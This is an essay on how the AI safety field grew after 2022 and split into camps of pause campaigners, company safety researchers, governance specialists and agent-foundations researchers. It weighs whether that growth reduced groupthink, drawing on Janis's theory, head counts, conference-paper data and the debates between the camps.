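# How growth split the AI safety field into camps, and what that did to groupthink and consensus

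## Groupthink, and how fast the AI safety field grew

AI safety is the field of people and organisations trying to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, especially harm that could follow if humans lost control of it. It differs from AI ethics, which deals mainly with harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Around 2022 the AI safety field had a few hundred people, many of whom read the same websites and depended on the same few donors. It has grown several-fold since, and camps have become visible. A camp here is a group of people who share a strategy, talk mostly to one another and count as a side in the field's arguments.

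A close community of like-minded people can talk itself into mistakes, which is usually called groupthink. Whether growth made the field less prone to it depends on what groupthink is, who the newcomers were, and whom they joined.

### What Janis meant by groupthink

In *Groupthink* (1971), the psychologist Irving Janis asked why able and experienced American officials had approved disastrous plans, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He blamed groupthink, a way of thinking that sets in when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that members no longer appraise the alternatives realistically.

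Janis noted that people who feel accepted by a group conform less outwardly, because they have less reason to fear punishment for speaking up. But the closer the group, the more each member wants to avoid disunity, and this inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Much of the suppression of dissent is therefore not deliberate, and even a group that prides itself on open debate can suffer from groupthink.

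*Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (Aldag, 2022) sets out the conditions for groupthink that Janis eventually settled on. Moderate to high cohesion is necessary but not sufficient. Faults in the group's structure make groupthink more likely: insulation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, no habit of methodical procedure, and members with similar social backgrounds and ideologies. So does stress, especially from an outside threat combined with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Recent failures add to the stress, as does a problem that seems too hard or seems to have no morally acceptable answer. Aldag, a critic of the theory, thinks research has given it almost no support, so the conditions are best read as things to look for in the field, not as established causes.

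Janis also described eight symptoms of groupthink, and later insisted that a diagnosis needs practically all of them. The examples below are Janis's own.

| Symptom | Illustration |
| --- | --- |
| Illusion of invulnerability | Shortly before Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel heard that his staff had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, and joked about it. |
| Rationalising away warnings | Planners expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks; when someone asked what would happen if it did not, they answered that four more weeks would. |
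| Belief in the group's own morality | President Johnson's advisers chose bombing targets by averaging scores on four factors, one of which was civilian deaths. |
| Stereotypes of opponents | President Kennedy's advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could wipe out Castro's air force. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted a doubting aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". |
| Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger attacked the Bay of Pigs plan in a memorandum and kept quiet about it in meetings. |
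| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and two of his senior ministers held widely differing assumptions about the invasion, which the meetings never brought out. |
| Mindguards, who shield the leader from bad news | Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to stop pressing his objections. |

The rest of the argument depends on distinguishing cohesion from homogeneity. Cohesion is how strongly members are tied to one another and want to stay in the group. Homogeneity is how alike they are in background and opinion. Survivors in a lifeboat may be intensely cohesive even if they have nothing in common, and a thousand people in different towns who read the same blog may agree on nearly everything without having met. Janis's cases also show that a group's make-up does not determine how well it performs. The advisers who handled the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 were essentially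 the same people who had approved the Bay of Pigs plan eighteen months before. Janis considered their handling of the missile crisis a success and credited changes that Kennedy had made to the way they deliberated.

Janis studied small groups that made decisions together, and the AI safety field has never made decisions as a single group. A funder's grantmaking staff, a company's safety team or the leadership of a campaign is much closer to the groups he studied. Applied to a whole field, "groupthink" can only mean more loosely that people settle on the views of those around them and stop weighing the alternatives. The condition of stress, at least, applies easily to the field, because people who think that AI may cause human extinction, perhaps soon, believe they face an outside threat as grave as any cabinet did.

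### The community of about 2022

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the AI safety community back to two research organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford a few years later. The rationalists, a subculture devoted to reasoning better, grew up around MIRI and gathered mostly on a shared blog called LessWrong. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, joined them from the early 2010s and came to dominate. Its main contribution was money. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had granted the field $330 million by 2023.

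The companies that build AI belonged to the same circle. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had each led the safety team at OpenAI before leaving, Amodei to start a rival, Anthropic, and Christiano to start a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. So by 2022, a safety researcher might work for a company, a charity or a university group and still be two or three acquaintances away from almost everyone else in the field.

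*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) found that about 80 people had published on the Alignment Forum, the field's main site for technical discussion, in the previous six months. It also mentions that 450 of effective altruism's roughly 2,000 highly engaged members were working on AI safety in 2021, which is more than McAleese's count of the entire full-time field a year later. Some of the 450 must have worked part-time or been missed by the count, but the overlap between effective altruism and AI safety was clearly very large.

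In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) identified four channels through which ideas travelled in this community: career advice and web forums, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, uses their study to describe close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. Some critics went further and called the field a "near-monoculture", a charge that Campos and Schiff trace partly to the influence of the rationalists.

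The field therefore met several of Janis's conditions. It was cohesive, its members had similar backgrounds, and it was somewhat insulated, since it published much of its work on its own forums without formal peer review. Whether it is still cut off from academia is disputed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field built a separate intellectual world and lost something by doing so. Directive leadership, another of Janis's conditions, is harder to show, because the field had revered figures and one dominant funder but nobody who could end a discussion.

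From 2015 on, the people around MIRI expected AI to become powerful suddenly and thought it extremely hard to make safe, while the newer group around Amodei, Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky expected gradual progress and thought the problem more tractable. Campos and Schiff describe a sector "bound to disagree despite a strong willingness to agree", and attribute the disagreement to a lack of feedback. Nobody can observe an extinction and learn from it, so evidence rarely settles which strategy works. This also makes conformity dangerous, because a shared mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

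### Four camps

Disagreements about strategy now line up with recognisable groups of people, four of which matter most here.

- Pause campaigners, such as the organisation PauseAI, work publicly to halt or slow the development of the most advanced AI, by protest, lobbying or mass persuasion.
- Company researchers do safety work inside the firms that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
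- Governance specialists work on laws, standards, institutions and international agreements, in think tanks and increasingly in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.
- Researchers in agent foundations do mathematical and conceptual work on what goal-directed agents are, which they mean to hold for any advanced AI and not only for today's models.

The camps differ in size. According to a 2025 list of organisations, PauseAI had 20 full-time workers and the active agent-foundations groups had eight in total. Many people belong to no camp, including most of the university researchers who have recently begun to publish on safety.

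### How much the field grew

In 2022, McAleese counted about 400 full-time equivalents working on AI safety, with 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He estimated the number at each organisation from staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and enquiries to staff. Other estimates from 2020 to 2022 ranged from about 50 to 300, though some covered only technical researchers. A separate estimate at the end of 2022 took the geometric mean of three methods and also arrived at 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. One of those methods reused McAleese's figures, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it appears.

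McAleese repeated the count in September 2025 and got about 1,100 people, 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. This time the list of organisations came from web searches and an AI research tool, and the number for each was an educated guess. Readers soon found errors in both directions. The list left out many Chinese groups and any academic who works on safety without using the label. It gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, but a member of the center put the number at 18. It also gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 people, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged. The 2022 count had given the same centre four. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from counting more broadly.

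The founding dates on the 2025 list provide a rough check on the field's growth. About 440 people on the list work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, which is more than the 2022 count for the whole field. A few of these organisations are offshoots of older groups, but the field still very probably doubled in three years. The fivefold rise in non-technical workers is much less certain, because about 60% of them were at organisations that already existed in 2022, and nobody knows how many of those workers the 2022 count missed.

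No comparable head count for 2026 has appeared. A review of the field's hiring that spring listed a reliable one among the data still needed. It projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in AI safety during 2026, about twice the field's entire 2025 workforce, though many will not find or take jobs in the field.

Conference papers show a steeper rise. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three large machine-learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into AI safety, reliability, ethics and fairness, or general work on capabilities.

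| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers at the conferences grew about twentyfold between 2022 and 2026. Their share of all accepted papers is a fairer measure, because the conferences also more than doubled in size, from 4,998 accepted papers to 11,979. That share rose about eightfold. The boundaries between the classes are unclear, and a model that sees only an abstract can mistake fashionable vocabulary for a research aim. The census also misses work published elsewhere, including much of the field's work on strategy. Across all eight years it found 26 papers on policy and governance and 27 on agent foundations, compared with 657 on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside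 a model. It captures very little of the work in three of the four camps.

Most of the growth in published safety research has come from people with no visible tie to the organisations that used to make up the field. The project searched the full texts of safety papers for any link to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. The 2019 sample is too small to be very reliable. The search also missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

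### Who belongs to the field

The head counts and the census disagree because McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, while the census counted papers on certain topics, whoever wrote them. A third approach is to count safety jobs inside the AI companies. *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Six months earlier, McAleese had listed 85 technical safety researchers at the first three companies combined and none at xAI. Hiring cannot explain a difference of that size. Olson counted about 200 people at OpenAI alone, where McAleese had 15, but she did not define a safety job. It could mean research on whether future systems will obey their makers, or the daily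 work of keeping abusive content off a chatbot.

There is no neutral way to settle what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, and no others. They find it appealing but at odds with how people in the field talk. It would include most of AI ethics, which McAleese's definition excludes.

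Groupthink depends on whose opinions shape whose, so the relevant boundary of the field is social. The census counts a doctoral student who publishes one paper on tricking image classifiers, though that student may have no view on a pause and no friends who hold one. A thousand such authors would make the field look more varied without changing the conversation among its leading figures. The head counts, though flawed, come closer to capturing the people who take part in that conversation.

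### The question

Growth could have reduced conformity in two ways. Newcomers with other backgrounds and opinions might have joined the existing circles, or the old community might have split into several, each as close-knit and uniform as the original, or more so. Either change would make the field as a whole more varied, but only the first would expose people to more disagreement from their own colleagues.

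A little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Suppose everyone in the field gives a number from 0 to 100 for some opinion, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The variance of those answers, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean, always splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance inside the camps + variance of the camps' averages

with each camp weighted by its size. The first part is the within-camp spread and the second the between-camp spread. Let half the field answer 20 and half answer 80. The total variance is 900 however the people are arranged. If all the 20s sit in one camp and all the 80s in another, the whole 900 lies between camps, and nobody ever hears a different number from a colleague. If each camp contains both in equal measure, the whole 900 lies within.

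Division can help prevent groupthink. Janis recommended that a group occasionally split into subgroups under different chairs, provided that they then "come back together to hammer out differences". The AI safety field has split into camps, but those camps may or may not come back together in this way. A range of opinions is also not enough if people don't voice them. Kennedy's advisers differed widely in private but sat through meetings that sounded unanimous.

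The central question is whether growth since 2022 has made people who work on AI safety more willing to consider and voice alternatives to what those around them believe. If disagreement has increased, the question is also how much of the increase is within camps and how much is only between them.

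## Pause campaigners and safety researchers inside AI companies

Pause campaigners and company researchers mostly share the fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. They disagree about whether someone with that fear should work for the companies building it. Several leaders of the campaigns came from the same community as the researchers they now criticise, so the dispute began among people who had read the same websites and often knew one another.

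### The pause letter and the campaigns that followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), many AI policy specialists objected strongly, and the dispute exposed an early conflict of identity between people worried about AI's present effects on society and people worried about what more powerful systems might do.

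Even among people who feared AI, few defended the six-month pause that the letter proposed. Many had signed to show support for some other measure, and when effective altruists held a debate on pausing AI later that year, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for it. Critics expected the companies to need longer than six months to prepare their next big training run, so they thought the pause would change nothing. They also worried that computing power would build up during the pause and allow a sudden leap once it ended.

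One pause advocate recalls that people in the field advised against publishing the letter, but that polls soon afterwards found most Americans in favour of regulating AI and largely positive about a pause. If that account is right, a community that talked mostly to itself had misjudged the public. But it is one campaigner's recollection, and polls taken after a burst of publicity cannot show what the public thought before it.

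Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 and took its central demand from the letter. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025) compares it with two other groups. All three want to prevent superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), at least until someone can build it safely.

| | PauseAI | Stop AI | ControlAI |
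| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Meindertsma founded it in 2023 as a network of local groups | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, after PauseAI refused to let them break the law | It grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up, in 2023 |
| Demand | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems | No superintelligence, ever | A legal ban on developing superintelligence |
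| Tactics | Lawful protests, often outside company offices | Blockades, interrupted talks, a founder's hunger strike | Advertising and lobbying of legislators, with no demonstrations |

The American branch of PauseAI says it has never worked with Stop AI. The distinction became urgent in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a senior Stop AI member. Stop AI said he had renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and warned the authorities and the companies.

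The campaigns have since become larger and better connected. Wynd Kaufmyn joined Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI in February 2025, and in June 2026 a jury convicted her, at 69, of trespass, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She received a 14-day sentence, with about a week left to serve after credit for time served. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) describes the conviction as the first for anti-AI activity. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that legislators in the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill. Food & Water Watch's petition supporting it, *Congress*, says the bill would also pause advanced AI until sufficient safety mechanisms exist, a much longer pause than the 2023 letter requested.

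Turnout has risen too. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, said in 2024 that its protests were often very small because people who really understood the issue "tend to not like protesting". In late November 2026, PauseAI's British branch drew hundreds of people to a march through London, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. That is still small for a London march.

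### The fossil fuel community

In 2022 the AI safety field had hardly split into sides, so working for an AI company did not look like joining the other side. That year Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the field to an imagined "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmentalists. Exxon would work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace would work on fossil fuel safety, and they would all go to the same parties. Campaigners and their critics have argued over the comparison since.

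Safety proponents had started the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. His co-founder Demis Hassabis had said that as superintelligence approached, it might be best to pause and study the systems in detail. OpenAI's founders warned from the start about how much damage AI could do, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company meant to be even more careful. According to Alexander, rationalists and effective altruists supplied most of a $580 million investment in Anthropic.

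Alexander was answering readers who wondered why people with such fears did not fight the companies. He began with the race between developers. He argued that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies most responsive to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to firms that care less about safety. He described the choice as OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

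The later superintelligence is built, the lower the chance of catastrophe should be, whether the company building it is careful or careless, because researchers will have had longer to work on safety. If slowing only the careful companies means that a careless one builds it in 2044 instead of a careful one in 2040, the chance of catastrophe rises unless four more years of research remove more risk than the careless builder adds. Alexander said that the dates were invented, and that the answer might be different with 2030 and 2060.

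A pause that binds every developer avoids this trade. It replaces C(2040) with C at some later date, which almost anyone who fears superintelligence would accept. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether governments, including China's, could agree on such a pause and enforce it. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded very hard. AI policy people asked him whether it was harder than the technical problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend, and he conceded the point.

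Alexander also argued that safety researchers would lose by breaking with the companies. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, but a break might lead them to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. A friendly company might also accept voluntary limits, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, which one team was then trying to negotiate. He called the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

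Some of these advantages are real and hard to get elsewhere. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits researchers inside the companies with winning a significant share of computing power for work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its makers intend. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university has, and developers keep their best models closed to outsiders. But some employees report having little more access than academics do, according to Transformer's article on the field's insularity.

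### The campaigners' case against working inside

One objection campaigners make to company safety work is that it lends the company legitimacy. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned decades ago not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He said some people in AI safety still sort companies into good guys and bad guys, although all of them are in the same race. On this view, a respected safety team mainly reassures regulators and customers while the company carries on as before.

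Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, and a co-author known as Gabe made the accusation more personal in 2023. The companies had begun to adopt responsible scaling policies, which are promises to match safeguards to their models' growing capabilities. Leahy and Gabe complained that many people in the field praised these policies loudly while privately believing that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. Because these people kept quiet about that belief, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could present a moratorium as an extreme position, and Leahy and Gabe kept hearing that most people in the field disagreed with them. The two called this silence lying for personal gain.

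Readers objected to the word "lying". One argued that someone who prefers a pause can honestly support a scaling policy, just as someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another asked whether most people at the companies really believed that progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were mistaking ordinary disagreement for dishonesty.

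Their evidence was many private conversations with people they did not name. If they reported these accurately, the field in 2023 was much like Kennedy's advisers before the Bay of Pigs, in that people had private doubts that they did not raise in the discussion. They proposed testing this by asking anyone who agreed with them to say so in public. Company researchers have since become more outspoken, at least about the risk. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Protesters were outside Downing Street within days. But Hubinger's estimate alone does not show whether he wants AI development to stop, since a believer in the careful developer could share it and conclude that Anthropic needs more safety researchers.

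The second objection is that the company changes the people who join it. In an exchange with effective altruists, one PauseAI leader argued that changing the industry from within is psychologically much harder than they suppose. The leader said that insiders are quickly captured and then rationalise together, using subtle habits of argument that always let them avoid an uncomfortable conclusion, and that technical safety work is what they trained for and the job with the highest status. This is close to Janis's account of how members of a cohesive group come to believe what the group needs them to believe. The argument's weakness is that it can be used to dismiss any insider who disagrees. A researcher who joined Anthropic, looked at the evidence and still thought the work worthwhile would sound just like one the company had captured.

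### Who joins, and who pays

Company researchers tend to be technically trained people who wanted resources that universities lacked. From the early 2010s, DeepMind and similar organisations offered them time, prestige and freedom to study alignment. The companies also pay far better. According to Transformer, the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff is about five times a typical doctoral stipend in computer science. Most of the money for these salaries comes from investors and customers, who provide it for the products the researchers are supposed to make safe.

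The campaigners' early leaders came from more varied backgrounds than the companies' staff, though several had ties to the old community. Elmore was an animal-welfare activist, and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, was a safety researcher doing a doctorate at Oxford. Both had backgrounds in effective altruism and AI safety. Members of PauseAI objected when Transformer called the groups anti-AI. They said that most people in PauseAI consider themselves techno-optimists and that many work with AI.

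On 20 October 2026 activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest that KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including a nurses' union, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Only a few partners come from AI risk circles, among them Evitable, which the Montreal AI professor David Krueger founded.

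These partners bring other reasons for slowing AI down, so the range of views at a protest is wider than it was in 2023. But this is weak evidence that discussion has become more open-minded, because a nurse can walk out for a day beside someone who fears extinction without either learning what the other thinks. Some protests against AI also have little to do with the AI safety field. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for a march in London on 5 December, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and does not mention extinction.

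The campaigns' money is harder to trace than the companies'. ControlAI has shown some independence from the field's main donor, Coefficient Giving, by criticising it for more than 500 words in its published plan. The unions and climate groups that joined the October walkout have their own members and budgets. Elsewhere, funding sources overlap, even in the press. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, funds Transformer's publisher. Transformer discloses both ties.

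### What dissent costs

The most concrete evidence about company researchers comes from a former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer anonymously, for fear of professional retaliation. The former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through every paper and blog post for unflattering implications before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. Few people will spend months on a study they expect the company to block, and the former employee said of the review, "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on."

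The important effect comes before the review, when researchers drop ideas at the start. Unlike a suppressed paper, whose annoyed author still knows what it found, a dropped idea never produces a result for colleagues to argue about. Someone could work at such a company for years, speak freely at every meeting and still never see the evidence that would have changed their mind. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than discussion of its downsides.

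It is unclear how common this is. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, remembers being fairly well insulated from the commercial side, though he suspects that would be harder today. Finke writes in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind report more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. Both OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their publication rules from about 2022, when they began to turn research into products.

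Finke tried to measure the companies' commitment by having a language model classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind as safety work or something else. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Readers quickly pointed out that the count had missed a separate Anthropic site devoted to alignment, and that the total is not a fair baseline because companies publish little of their work on making models more capable. The measure has a more basic limit as evidence about dissent, because everything it counted had already passed review.

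Company researchers also have friendships at stake. Transformer wrote that it was hard to imagine a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at a leading AI company. These ties also affect people outside the companies, since a non-profit researcher who publicly calls Anthropic reckless may be criticising a flatmate's employer.

The PauseAI leader who wrote about capture said effective altruists assumed that AI safety meant staying on good terms with the companies, and dismissed a pause mostly because they worried about their reputation and access. The leader said they also treated anything short of a full international pause as failure, and so overlooked how public pressure could help smaller measures. One effective altruist rejected this account and attributed the disagreement to a few uncertain quantities, such as how the public would receive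 a pause movement, how much good safety work is possible inside a company and how likely catastrophe is. The same person asked PauseAI for figures on what its advocacy had achieved and at what cost.

That exchange also suggested that people who had shared a community a few years earlier could no longer tell one another's organisations apart. The effective altruist at first blamed PauseAI for a stunt at an effective altruism conference, where a protester interrupted a talk and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust that helps govern Anthropic. The protester came from Stop AI, whose founders PauseAI had already thrown out. The effective altruist checked with a friend, apologised and withdrew the accusation.

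Campaigners who go too far can lose their place. PauseAI forbids illegal action, and the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, quickly parted with a new director of public engagement after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI laboratories the proper response to the risks. It is less clear what happens to campaigners who come to respect company safety work. They would have reason to expect attacks, since Stop AI has attacked even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants the race stopped, and Leahy and Gabe called tactful allies liars.

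### Disagreements inside each camp

The campaigners disagree about the goal. PauseAI wants to wait until superintelligence is safe, while Stop AI wants nobody to build it at all. This has no practical effect yet because both want development to halt now, and some people in PauseAI consider the two groups to be on the same side for that reason. The disagreement would matter a great deal if researchers announced that they had solved the safety problem.

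They also disagree about breaking the law. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, had found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that a radical wing can help moderates by drawing attention to a cause. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but raised the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Violence, however, can discredit the whole movement, including the moderates. PauseAI would not permit illegal protests, and two members left to found Stop AI. The disagreement was then between two groups instead of inside one, and each group became more uniform without anyone having to change their mind.

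A newer argument is about how broad the coalition should be. PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions, but it fears that AI will become a partisan issue in America, as climate change has. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, thinks an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would fill up with passionate people who badly misunderstand the situation, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use.

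Company researchers argue more about methods and about which research is worth doing, and they are quick to criticise rival companies whose safeguards look weak. In late 2025, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and works outside the companies, had called the field's enthusiasm for that research "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Employees find it harder to discuss in print whether their company should stop training new models altogether. Outsiders probably underestimate how much company researchers disagree, because campaigners quarrel in public while company researchers have to get their criticism past a communications team.

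### Ngo's two scenarios

During the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI and has since left, described two ways the AI safety community might develop. In the first, it becomes the community that knows most about the newest AI systems. Talented young researchers join for the interesting conversations, as talented young people once joined the early computer hackers. They build things and learn how the models behave, so they do better safety research. When the public eventually demands regulation, many competent and reasonable people are ready to staff the institutions.

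In the second scenario, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of the most able researchers. One such researcher, a friend of Ngo's, had already been told at a safety gathering that he was "worse than Hitler". Members feel guilty about paying for ChatGPT and take despair as a sign of seriousness. Some exaggerate the dangers of present models to win support. Just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power, safety advocates obstruct useful alignment research because it might also make AI more capable, and the regulations they win are full of loopholes. Ngo admitted that both scenarios were caricatures, but he thought pause advocacy risked pushing the field towards the second.

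A reader asked Ngo to state his conflict of interest clearly. The reader recalled becoming much fonder of advertising after joining Google, then slowly more cynical again after leaving. Within the hour, Ngo added a note saying he worked at OpenAI and the views were his own. The reader's anecdote is better evidence for the campaigners' theory of capture than most of their own evidence, because the reader is describing how their own views changed in both directions.

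Other readers disputed the argument. One reversed the scenarios, suggesting that the researchers might make steady progress but too slowly, or speed up the race by attracting talent to AI. The campaigners might build a broad coalition, win national laws and move huge sums into solutions, as the climate movement has. Ngo accepted that he was appealing to intuition. He wrote that he too wanted AI development to go more slowly, and that he was asking campaigners to watch the effect on the community's culture, not to stop campaigning. Another reader called the choice false because people could believe whatever the activists had right and reject the rest.

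The deepest disagreement was over how hard alignment is. Some of Ngo's critics thought it plainly harder than building more powerful AI, and argued that solving alignment too early does no harm, while building superintelligence too early might kill everyone. Ngo replied that nobody knows which is harder, and that eminent scientists have often called something impossible a few years before it was done. He also doubted that anyone could solve alignment without experiments on real systems, which a strict pause would forbid. People have good reason to join a company if they expect such experiments to work, and to protest outside it if they think the problem is hopeless in the short term. Ngo observed that most readers seemed to disagree with him.

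Three years later, parts of both scenarios have come true. Safety research has become popular among machine-learning researchers, though most of those now publishing it have no visible tie to the old community and may never have had the conversations Ngo hoped for. Climate groups have joined the October walkout, and a commenter on Finke's analysis wrote that the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams at all. Ngo had imagined a single community that would go one way or the other, but it grew large enough to go both ways, and the people who wanted to study the models no longer had to persuade those who wanted to stop their development.

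## Governance specialists and agent-foundations researchers

Growth changed governance specialists and agent-foundations researchers more than it changed pause campaigners and company researchers, who argue the loudest. Governance specialists were a fringe of the old community and are now one of the largest groups in the field. Only a handful of people still work full-time on agent foundations, which used to be close to the field's centre.

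### A record of 323 events

A 2026 dataset lists 323 documented events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, such as foundings, papers, grants and laws. It places agent foundations in a category called "foundations and strategy", along with forecasting, research on how machines might learn human values, and broad thinking about humanity's future. That category accounts for 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% of those from 2024 to 2026.

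The percentages exaggerate the collapse of foundations and strategy. This category accounted for six of the nine events recorded in the early period (67%) and about five of the 82 recorded in the latest period, not counting grants (6%). It therefore produced roughly as many recorded events in the last two and a half years as in the first nine years, and its share fell because everything else grew.

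The compiler also warns that the number of events partly reflects how thoroughly the search covered each period. Events from the early years came largely from later retrospectives, while recent ones came from primary sources in much more detail. This inflates the recent totals. It may also distort the shares, because a summit leaves a dated official record, while a year of theoretical work can leave nothing for a compiler to find.

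Head counts show the same pattern, with about 500 non-technical workers on the 2025 list and eight people in agent foundations. The census of conference papers doesn't help here because it captured so little of either camp's work.

Grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, according to the same dataset. The rise was uneven. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The dataset's governance totals for 2020 and 2021, $1.5 million and $3.6 million, are too small to include one year's share of that commitment.

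### From dead end to profession

Many people in the field once considered governance a dead end. Three AI safety experts interviewed in 2024 said the field had underestimated what policy and public support could achieve, and one blamed rationalists' mistrust of governments. A reader replied that the early members had so little political talent that they would probably have failed anyway. In that view, the field took up policy at about the right time, when people suited to it had begun to arrive.

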